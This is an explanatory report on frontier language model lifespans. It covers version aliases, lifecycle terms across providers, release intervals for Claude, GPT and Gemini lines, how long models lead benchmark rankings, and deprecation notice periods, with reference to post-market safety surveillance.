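# How long frontier language models stay in service, and how that compares with the time drug and device safety signals take

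## What is a model version, and when does its life begin and end?

A frontier model is a general-purpose language model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. The main developers include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). They sell access to models that run in data centres, and replace those models within months. Drugs and medical devices usually stay in use far longer, yet regulators and researchers have often needed years to establish that one causes a particular harm. Some harms from language models may also become visible only after many people have used them, so it matters how long researchers can study a model before its developer withdraws it.

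Measuring how long a model stays in service requires careful definitions, because the name "GPT-4o" has referred to several different models, which have gone out of service on different days in different places.

### Families, versions and aliases

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. To serve the model, a provider loads the weights onto its computers and runs the model on text that people send through a chat app or that other companies' software sends through an API (application programming interface). Each API request names the model that should answer it.

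What users see from a model version can change slightly even though its weights are fixed, because other software affects the output. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* mentions the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which turns the model's probabilities into words. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed under a given name but sometimes updates this software, and it warns that small differences in behaviour can follow. OpenAI's *Changelog* records two similar changes from early 2026. In February OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster with the same weights, and in March it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 took in images, which could improve some answers.

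Microsoft, whose Foundry cloud service offers models from many developers, distinguishes between model families, versions and variants. A family is a generation of models, such as GPT-4o or GPT-5. A version is one dated release within a family. A variant is a size or capability tier, such as GPT-5-mini beside GPT-5. The version, which developers also call a snapshot, is the unit that has a lifespan.

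GPT-4o has three versions in OpenAI's API, each identified by its release date: `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` and `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`. A company that puts the August identifier in its software gets the August weights for as long as OpenAI serves them.

The shorter name `gpt-4o` is an alias that OpenAI can point to different versions. It originally pointed to the May version. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* shows it pointing to the August version, though the November one is newer. A developer in the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* recalled that OpenAI made the switch about a month after the August release, and OpenAI's changelog has no entry for it. Software that requested `gpt-4o` throughout 2024 therefore changed models partway through the year without any change to its own code.

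OpenAI introduced another name, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, on 15 August 2024 to point to whichever GPT-4o model ChatGPT was using. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* lists no dated version for it. In 2025, a post in the forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality* reported that `chatgpt-4o-latest` had been updated that week, while `gpt-4o` still pointed to the August 2024 version. A researcher who tested `chatgpt-4o-latest` twice, some months apart, may have tested two different models and had no identifier for going back to the earlier one.

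It is hard to tell from a name whether it is an alias or a fixed version. Anthropic has left dates out of its identifiers since its 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a single fixed version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for a dated one. Google has some names that are openly movable, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, which it switches with each new release after two weeks' notice by email. It also redirects names that once belonged to one model. Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` on 13 August 2026 and began routing requests for that name to `gemini-3.8-flash` on 8 October, so software that uses the old name still gets answers, but from a different model.

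### Lifecycle states

Providers publish the state of each version but use different terms. OpenAI has three states. An active model has no announced retirement, a deprecated one has a shutdown date but still works, and a model in shutdown no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists four states: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. A legacy model gets no more updates and might be deprecated later. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* used "legacy" in much the same way.

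On Bedrock, the cloud service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a "legacy" model already has an end date, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. OpenAI and Anthropic call such a model "deprecated". Microsoft's documentation uses "deprecated" for a model that still works, but the status field in its API uses "Deprecated" for one that has stopped working and "Deprecating" for one that still works. Anyone who collects these dates with a program could confuse the two meanings of "deprecated".

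| Common term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In service, before deprecation | Active | Active, Legacy | Preview, Generally Available, Legacy | Active |
| Deprecated (still works) | Deprecated | Deprecated | Deprecated | Legacy |
| Retired (no longer answers) | Shutdown | Retired | Retired | End-of-Life |

Deprecation commonly means the provider's announcement that it will withdraw a version on a stated date. Retirement is the date after which the version no longer answers requests on a given platform. Most cases fit these definitions, but some do not. Microsoft sets a retirement date when it launches a generally available model, and that date is public long before the model reaches the "deprecated" stage, when new customers lose access. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 without giving a retirement date. Google called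 `gemini-3.7-flash` deprecated on the day it began sending that model's requests elsewhere, which is a retirement by the definition above.

Anthropic also gives each active model a date before which it will not retire the model. This date is only a minimum, so it is a poor guide to when the model will actually be retired. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the date was 15 October 2026, and the model was still active at the end of November.

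### Five ways to time a model

At least five different durations can pass for the length of a model's life.

The **release interval** is the number of days between one release and the next. It depends on whether one counts the releases of one model, one company or the whole industry. GPT-4o's second version came 85 days after its first, but OpenAI released the smaller GPT-4o mini in between, so the interval was shorter for the company and shorter still for the industry.

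**Time as the leading model** runs from a model's release until another model overtakes it. Measuring this time requires a common scale, such as the index that the research group Epoch AI builds from benchmark results. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* ranks that version first of the 56 models tracked at its release, with a score of 128. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* gives a score of 130 for an Anthropic model released on 20 June 2024, so the lead lasted 38 days at most. The margin is only two points, and a different set of tests might change the date. The August version of GPT-4o scores 127, so a newer version in a product line need not be stronger.

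The **notice period** is the time between the deprecation announcement and retirement. Providers promise different minimums, from two weeks for some previews to six months for OpenAI's main models.

**Service life** runs from a version's public release to its retirement on a named platform. The date in a version's identifier only approximates its release date, so the starting date needs checking. For example, OpenAI recorded the release of `o3-deep-research-2025-06-26` on 24 June 2025, two days before the date in its name. Previews also have to count, because a measure that started at general availability would miss models like Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released as a preview in November 2025 and shut down in March 2026, directing users to a successor that was also a preview.

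**Usage life** is the period in which a version keeps a substantial share of the traffic it once had. Any cutoff for "substantial" is a choice, and the data are mostly private. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the model was still available there, but OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

These measures can differ widely. For example, suppose a developer releases version A on day 0, when it is the strongest model available.

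| Day | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A rival releases a stronger model | Time as the leading model: 40 days |
| 90 | The same developer releases version B | Release interval: 90 days |
| 180 | A's daily traffic falls below a tenth of its peak | Usage life: 180 days |
| 420 | The developer announces A's retirement | Notice period begins |
| 480 | A stops answering on the developer's own API | Notice period: 60 days; service life there: 480 days |
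| 570 | A stops answering on a cloud platform | Service life there: 570 days |

Correct answers to how long version A lasted range from 40 to 570 days, depending on what is measured. An investor may care about the 40 days. A company that has built a product on A needs to know about the 60 days it has to move off it. For someone looking for rare harms, the 180 days of heavy use matter because that is when most of the people A could harm encounter it, and the 480 or 570 days of availability matter because an investigator can keep testing A until the last platform withdraws it.

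The measures can also change independently. If this developer keeps releasing a version every 90 days and keeps each one on its API for 480 days, it will have five or six versions in service at any time (480 ÷ 90 ≈ 5.3). Halving the release interval would double that number without changing how long each version stays in service, although users may well leave each version sooner.

### One version, several endings

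The last two rows of the invented timeline have many real counterparts. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but made no change to the API at the time. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use it in their Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Existing conversations continued with newer models, so one chat history may contain answers from two or more versions.

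GPT-4o has no single retirement date. In OpenAI's API, the May 2024 version had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, and the August and November versions will shut down on 14 January 2027. On its cloud, Microsoft retired the May and August versions from one class of deployments, called Standard, on 31 March 2026 and automatically upgraded those deployments to GPT-5.1, a model from another family. Yet Microsoft's June schedule still listed 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for all three versions.

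Anthropic's models also have different end dates on different platforms. In 2025 Anthropic stated that versions with the same date were identical on every platform, so the platforms differ only in how long they keep each version. Anthropic's own API stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists 14 October as the model's end date on Bedrock. For the older Claude 3 Haiku, the date also varied by region. AWS ended it in most regions on 10 September 2026 and in its Canadian region on 27 November, seven months after Anthropic's own API had stopped serving it.

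A model can also continue to exist after it is retired. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. Still, the public and most outside researchers can no longer use a retired version.

A model with published weights has no overall retirement date, though its service life on a particular cloud platform can be measured. Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models and run them on their own machines. When AWS removed the largest Llama 3.1 model from Bedrock on 7 July 2026, downloaded copies kept working, and neither AWS nor Meta can recall them. If somebody finds a serious fault in such a model, people who run their own copies can keep using it even after cloud platforms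 withdraw it.

### Why the length of a life matters for safety

Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of safety evidence after a product is in general use. Drug regulators rely on it because a trial with a few thousand patients can miss a side effect that affects one person in ten thousand. An early result of surveillance is a safety signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to investigate. A safety action is a formal step such as a recall, a withdrawal or a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label). The action normally comes after the signal, sometimes long after, so a study that measures the time to action will report a longer delay than one that measures the time to signal.

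This works best when the product stays the same while the evidence builds up. A complaint from late 2024 that names only "GPT-4o" could concern any of the three dated versions, or whatever ChatGPT was running that day. Pooling such complaints may mix a faulty version with sound ones. Once a version is retired, investigators can no longer test it for a suspected fault. Anthropic lists the loss of models for ongoing and comparative studies among the downsides of retirement. A signal that appears after retirement can still be useful if later models share the fault, but someone has to show that they do.

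## How often are new frontier models released?

Between February and November 2026, Anthropic released a new version of Claude Opus about every two months and a new Claude model of some kind about every 25 days. By one count, seven large developers together released a flagship model every eight days in roughly the first half of the year. The interval within a single product line, such as Opus, is the best guide to how soon a version has a successor, because a developer that withdraws a version usually recommends a newer one from the same line.

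### One product line: Claude Opus

Anthropic sells Claude in several tiers. Haiku is the smallest, Sonnet is mid-sized and Opus is larger. In June 2026 Anthropic added Fable, which scored higher on Epoch AI's index than any Opus version then available.

The 2026 release dates for Opus follow from the dates before which Anthropic promises not to retire each model, because each of those falls exactly a year after release. Epoch AI keeps its own table of release dates, which runs to August 2026, and the two sources agree on all eight Claude models that can be checked this way, including Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Opus 5.5 came too late for that table. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* has it joining on 25 September, three days after the date that Anthropic's page implies. (Arena, earlier called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by users' votes.)

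| Version | Release date | Days since the previous Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 448 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |

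The first date comes from the model's identifier, so the public release may have been a few days later, which would barely change the 448-day interval.

Opus releases became more frequent after that long gap. The three intervals from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 average 86 days, and the next four average 57. Those four show no trend, and the second was the shortest.

By the end of November, 69 days had passed since the release of Opus 5.5 without a successor, already longer than three of the previous four intervals. This latest interval is right-censored, meaning that it is still running and only its minimum length is known. Leaving it out biases the average downwards, because long intervals are more likely than short ones to be unfinished at the time of counting. Including it at its minimum length raises the recent average from 57 days to 60.

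Anthropic releases its other tiers on different schedules. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026, the intervals between Sonnet releases were 124, 125, 87, 130, 141, 133 and 90 days. Only the last might indicate a faster pace, and there had already been an 87-day interval in 2025. A new Haiku model has come out each October since 2024, about a sixth as often as new Opus models.

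### OpenAI's main line

OpenAI's main line is hard to trace before August 2025 because the company was selling its GPT models alongside a separate series of reasoning models, such as o1 and o3. The dates below start with GPT-5 because it replaced GPT-4o and several of the reasoning models as ChatGPT's default, according to 9to5Mac. The last date, 17 November, comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), and the rest come from OpenAI and Epoch AI.

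| Version | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

The average interval is 67 days and the median is 75. The intervals vary but aren't getting shorter, and the last three average 69 days. The shortest was 28 days because GPT-5.2 was, according to 9to5Mac, a "code red" release in response to Google's Gemini. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November.

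GPT-5.3 is missing from the table because OpenAI never released it as a general flagship. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, on 5 February 2026 and a chat model, GPT-5.3 Instant, in early March. Counting the coding model as part of the main line would split the 84-day interval into 56 and 28 days, and would lower the median for the whole series from 75 days to 56.

A model's release date can also be ambiguous. GPT-5.3 Codex reached OpenAI's API on 24 February, 19 days after the date in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI's changelog dates the API release of GPT-6 Astra to 3 September, but Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported at the launch that a group of enterprise customers would get the model first, with API users following in the coming days. A difference of a few days matters little for an interval of two months, but more in a pooled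 count, where intervals are about a week.

The interval between releases also depends on more than how fast a developer can build models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI delayed the model to add safeguards after a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without the delay, the 56-day interval before Astra's release would have been shorter, and the 75-day interval after it might have been longer.

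OpenAI also released several cheaper models between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes these releases as an effort to offer flagship-level performance at a fraction of the cost. With them included, the average interval between OpenAI's releases over those 75 days was 19 days. If GPT-6.2 Sol is counted as the third Sol model in eight weeks, OpenAI's most frequently updated line is one of its cheaper ones.

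### Google's Gemini

Google has two main lines, the more capable Pro and the cheaper Flash. In 2026, Pro releases slowed while Flash releases sped up. Google released three dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, on 31 March, 6 May and 5 June, according to Epoch AI. Gemini 3 Pro followed after 166 days and Gemini 3.1 Pro after another 93, on 19 February 2026. Epoch AI's table lists no newer Pro model up to the start of August, more than five months later.

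Gemini Flash releases became much more frequent after Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out 153 days after Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.6 Flash followed 63 days later, and Gemini 3.7 Flash 23 days after that. Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash within eight weeks.

The release date of the next top-of-the-range generation is less clear. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first in Arena's text ranking of 28 October 2026. If Carbon is the successor to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap between them was at most 251 days. A gap of that length would be the longest in Google's top line since the first Gemini.

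### Why pooled figures mislead

Suppose two developers each release a model every 60 days. Together they release two models in every 60 days, so an observer who puts both on one list finds a release every 30 days on average. Neither developer has sped up. Release rates add, and the average interval on the pooled list is

1 ÷ (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + …),

where T₁, T₂ and so on are the developers' own average intervals. Eight developers with a 60-day interval would produce a pooled interval of 7.5 days.

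The two lines in the tables above roughly follow this pattern. The five Opus releases of 2026 came 57 days apart on average, and the five main OpenAI releases from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2 Astra came 64 days apart. Combining all ten releases into one list gives an average gap of 32 days. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out only seven days apart, but no user of a single line got a new version that quickly.

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) gives the most detailed pooled count, with 67 releases from 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, to 16 July 2026. It includes flagship text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It excludes image, video and embedding models, and counts several models launched by one developer on the same day as one release.

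| Year | Releases | Average interval, all seven developers | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 38 days | | |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days | 116 days | 103 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days | 55 days | 52 days |
| 2026 to mid-July | 23 | 8 days | 29 days | 35 days |

The average time between releases in 2024 ranges from about nine to 58 days, depending on which models are counted. Segreto's rules give an average of 29 days. Epoch AI's release table, which includes small models and models from many more developers, has about 40 separate release dates that year, or one every nine days. Counting only models that took first place on Epoch AI's index would leave six releases, an average of 58 days apart.

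Applying the rules also takes judgement. Segreto wrote in July 2026 that Meta had not released a frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025. But Epoch AI's table lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, and gives the first a score close to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting both would barely change an average based on 23 releases, but it would give Meta two frontier releases in 2026 instead of none.

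### Have individual developers sped up?

Segreto attributes the eight-day figure largely to more developers releasing frontier models. That explains why the pooled interval is so much shorter than any single developer's, but it explains less of the change since 2024, because the two leading developers also released more often. From 2024 to mid-2026, the pooled interval shrank by a factor of 3.6, Anthropic's by a factor of 4 and OpenAI's by 2.9. Segreto found, however, that Google's interval widened in the first half of 2026.

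Recalculating Anthropic's figures from Epoch AI's dates gives the same results, 55 days for 2025 and 29 days for the first half of 2026. The average interval between Anthropic's releases has since shortened a little more, to 22 days from Sonnet 5 on 30 June to Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

But the composition problem also appears within a single developer, because adding a product line shortens a developer's average interval between releases just as a new developer shortens the industry's. Anthropic's average interval fell by a factor of four from 2024 to 2026, yet it continued to release Sonnet models about every four months. The average fell because Anthropic resumed Opus releases after a gap of more than a year, then released Opus models at shorter intervals, and added the Fable line. Two of the six releases after Sonnet 5 were Fable models.

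Whether developers have accelerated depends on whether one counts all their models or only those in a single line. Anthropic and OpenAI each release new models roughly three to four times as often as in 2024. Within individual lines, the pace since mid-2025 has increased modestly for Opus, slightly at best for Sonnet, and not at all for OpenAI's main line. Google's Flash line has sped up and its Pro line has slowed down.

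If the interval between releases kept halving every year, Segreto's figures would reach one release a day around 2029, but he doubts that will happen. Part of the recent halving came from developers shipping improvements as point releases instead of saving them for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once. The flat intervals in OpenAI's main line since GPT-5 are consistent with his doubt, because OpenAI was already using point releases throughout that period.

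### How long does a model stay in the lead?

Most of the evidence on how long models lead comes from two public rankings, which measure different things.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests on subjects such as mathematics and programming. No single benchmark works for long, because models eventually score near 100% and the test stops separating them. Epoch AI therefore fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model with capability C is

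1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is the steepness of its curve. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores that models have actually obtained. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other models fall into place around them. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Some results come from the developers themselves, who may pick flattering ones, and Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards.

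In July 2026 Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI used the index to measure how long each leading model had stayed on top. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead at 98 days, followed by o1-mini at 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 84. After GPT-4, 17 more models took the lead, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets this partly as a sign of fiercer competition, but OpenAI also often overtook its own models. In Epoch AI's later release table, the lead changes 17 times between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, and eight of those changes are from one OpenAI model to another. From 16 April to 18 November 2025, the top model was always from OpenAI, first o3, then o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days, followed by four more OpenAI models that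 led for a combined 180 days. OpenAI therefore led for several times as long as any one of its models did in this period.

The individual durations are also imprecise, because Lee counted any increase in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026 Epoch AI announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, as ProPakistani reported. In the data behind Lee's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led again, 161.3 to 161.0. In Epoch AI's later table, Fable 5 leads 162.5 to 161.7. The order changed because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds models and test results, and each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. Depending on the version of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro's lead either ended after 47 days or was still running ten weeks after its release.

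The second-longest lead, o1's 98 days, is correct only if Gemini 2.5 Pro, which overtook o1, came out on 25 March 2025. Epoch AI's release table dates it to 31 March, which would make o1's lead 104 days. GPT-4's lead is more than three times as long with either date. Lee notes that several of the later leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

Arena ranks models by what people prefer. A visitor enters a prompt, compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one competitor beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings. Smith, Ermis and colleagues describe this process in their study of the leaderboard and examine how developers' private testing of models before release can distort the rankings. A high rating means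 that people liked a model's answers, which is related to, but not the same as, the ability that benchmarks test.

Smith (2026) reports an LMArena analysis that found a model now holds first place for about 35 days on average. Most former leaders drop out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten in about seven. Smith's article doesn't give the number of models or the spread around the average, so the figure is weaker evidence than Lee's. Tunguz (2026), an investor, puts the average time at the top at 41 days. These averages are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's median, because a few very long or very short leads shift an average much more than a median. Still, all three estimates fall between five and seven weeks.

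Rankings can give different dates for the end of a model's lead. Lee dated each change of leader on Epoch AI's index to the new leader's release, so GPT-4 lost first place there on 29 February 2024. On Arena, a new model first has to collect votes, and Claude 3 Opus did not pass GPT-4 until late March (Willison, 2024). The difference of about four weeks is small compared with GPT-4's year at the top, but it is more than half the length of a typical lead today.

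A model stays in service after it loses the lead. Claude 3 Opus led Epoch AI's index for 40 days in the spring of 2024, and Anthropic kept it on its API until January 2026, about 21 months after a stronger model appeared. By the time of Smith's article, Claude 3 Opus had fallen to 139th place on Arena.

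## How much warning do providers give before withdrawing a model?

Providers usually give two to six months' warning before withdrawing a language model from their APIs. Google has sometimes given less than two weeks, and in October 2026 it replaced two models on the day it announced the change. Providers give these warnings only after deciding to withdraw a model, but Anthropic and Microsoft also commit at launch to keeping a model available, for about a year and 18 months respectively.

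### The written rules

The table gives the rules that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google Cloud (Google's platform for business customers) publish in their documentation. A generally available model is one the provider supports for everyday business use, while a preview is an early release that may still change.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Commitment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants and image models, possibly 2 weeks for previews | None stated |
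| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | No retirement for about a year |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days, or 30 for previews | A retirement date 18 months away, or typically at least 90 days for previews |
| Google Cloud | No length stated | None stated |

OpenAI's specialised variants include chat, coding and deep-research models. Its notice periods apply unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster withdrawal. In August 2026, OpenAI also promised as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but its current page omits that sentence. The current page also includes image models in the three-month group, unlike the August version. OpenAI gave 182 days' notice for `gpt-image-1.5` in June and 92 days' notice for `gpt-image-2` in November.

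Microsoft publishes a model's retirement date at launch, so its 60-day notice is only a reminder. It does not grant extensions, but it reserves the right to retire a model early over security or compliance problems. Some models from other developers are available on its platform for less time, such as 12 months. In 2025 Microsoft promised only a "not sooner than" date, typically one year after launch.

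Google, by contrast, now announces retirement dates later than it did in 2025. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle*, stable models in 2025 typically came with a retirement date. Google retired each version of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly a year after its release. By May 2026, Google was announcing a model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version, and it listed the new Gemini 3.5 Flash with no date.

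Amazon Bedrock sets its own schedule for withdrawing Claude models, and Google does the same for the Claude models it manages. Anthropic therefore advises cloud customers to check which dates apply to them instead of waiting for an email.

### Anthropic: the minimum has become the norm

Every notice in Anthropic's log gives at least 60 days' warning. The first, in September 2024, gave users of Claude 1 and Claude Instant 63 days. The next two were much longer, at 181 days for Claude 2 (issued in January 2025) and 189 days for Claude 3 Opus (issued that June). Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got 76 days and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 114.

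Since December 2025, Anthropic has made six announcements withdrawing seven models, each with 60 to 62 days' notice. The half-year notices of 2025 now look like exceptions.

The timing of these announcements has also become fairly regular. Anthropic announced Opus 4.1's retirement two months before the first anniversary of its release and retired it on that anniversary. It announced the retirements of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 within a day of their first anniversaries, so users had those models for about two months longer.

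### OpenAI: six months, with exceptions

OpenAI's log goes back further and is less regular. The table shows some of the main withdrawals, with notice periods calculated from the log's dates.

| Announced | Models | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | Codex (four models) | 3 days |
| 6 July 2023 | GPT-3 and related models | 182 days |
| 6 June 2024 | GPT-4-32k | 365 days |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.5 preview | 91 days |
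| 22 April 2026 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, o1 | 184 days |
| 11 June 2026 | GPT-5, o3 | 183 days |
| 1 October 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 182 days |
| 14 October 2026 | The later GPT-4o versions, GPT-4.1 | 92 days |

Access to Codex, an early line of programming models, may have ended less suddenly than the three-day notice suggests. The July 2023 announcement again lists one of the four models, `code-davinci-002`, with a shutdown date in January 2024, so OpenAI seems to have kept it running in some form.

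OpenAI gave 92 days' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although its rule would give their users six months because neither is a preview or a specialised variant. Two weeks earlier, it had given six months for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Codex, even though its policy uses GPT-5.3 Codex as an example of a model that needs only three. In its log, OpenAI neither explains the shorter notice nor invokes the safety and compliance exception. A thread started on OpenAI's developer forum on 30 October objected to the shutdown "without required notice" and had no replies by 23 November.

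The rule appears to be recent. OpenAI's changelog has no entry announcing it between mid-January and 7 August 2026, but it was on the deprecations page by August. Its wording there mentions GPT-5.3 Codex, which reached the API on 24 February, so that wording cannot be older. On 22 April, OpenAI was already giving similar notice, with three months for most previews and specialised variants and six months for its main models. The Codex withdrawal of 2023 therefore broke no rule known to have existed at the time, but OpenAI gave the GPT-4o notice after it had published its six-month minimum.

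These logs can contain mistakes. In *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about the April 2026 announcement, a developer pointed out that OpenAI had listed a GPT-4 preview for shutdown in October, although it had already shut that model down in March. OpenAI had also mistakenly included an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. Such errors matter more for individual models than for the overall pattern.

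### Google: from 103 days to none

Google often reroutes requests for an old model to a newer one instead of letting them fail. The notice periods below run from the announcement to the day the old model itself stopped, or will stop, answering requests on the Gemini API, Google's interface for developers. The 2026 dates up to October come from Google's release notes, and the later ones from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notes.

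| Model | Announced | End of service | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 February | 1 June | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February | 9 March | 11 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 7 May | 25 May | 18 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October | 8 October | 0 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 November | 1 December | 29 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December | 15 December | 14 days |

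The 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview was shorter than the two-week minimum in Google's rule for previews, as quoted in a reply in the forum thread *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND*. Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash were not previews, yet Google's release notes have no earlier entry about withdrawing either of them. Customers may have heard another way.

Assurances that a model will stay available for now have not lasted long either. On 18 September Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said it had not deprecated them and would serve them "until further notice". It deprecated two of them 45 days later. Still, the Pro and Flash models outlasted their earliest retirement date on Google Cloud, which Google had moved in April to 16 October.

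Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October as its most capable model. It deprecated Argon in favour of Gemini 4 Carbon 49 days later, the shortest interval between release and deprecation in the table. Google expects existing software to keep working because the two models have the same interface, rate limits and prices per token (the unit of text by which providers charge). But Carbon can use more tokens on a hard task, which makes its answers slower and more expensive.

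Rerouting makes short notice easier on customers, but it can mislead someone investigating the old model, because a test sent to the old name still returns a plausible answer from another model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did something similar with the aliases `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner`. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI models, they ended as separate names on 24 July 2026, and DeepSeek mapped them to two modes of one newer model.

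### Products built on other companies' models

People who use a model through another company's product also depend on that company's notice. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, lets users choose among models from several developers. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six of them in 32 days, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic has promised to keep Opus 4.6 on its own API until at least February 2027. GitHub gave 25 days' notice for GPT-4.1 (*Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1*, 2026) and removed it from Copilot more than seven months before its scheduled shutdown in OpenAI's API.

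Users who follow a provider's advice may soon have to switch models again. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro as the replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was due to be removed from Copilot on 31 July. On that day, GitHub announced the removal of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Other platforms give more notice. Databricks' *Generative AI models maintenance policy* provides for three months' notice before a model is retired. Chat apps can give less notice than any of these. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

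### Why providers withdraw models

Serving capacity is the reason providers give most clearly for withdrawing models. A provider has to keep a model's weights loaded on some of its machines for as long as customers may call it, even if few do. Those machines are unavailable for newer models, which are usually in higher demand. Anthropic states that it retires models to ensure capacity for new releases. Google also cited capacity when it restricted access to Gemini 2.5.

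OpenAI has given somewhat different reasons. In September 2025 it said usage of the models it was withdrawing was declining. In April 2026 it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. Several developers in the *Deprecation notice* thread found this unconvincing. One argued that withdrawing models people had relied on for years would make their products less reliable.

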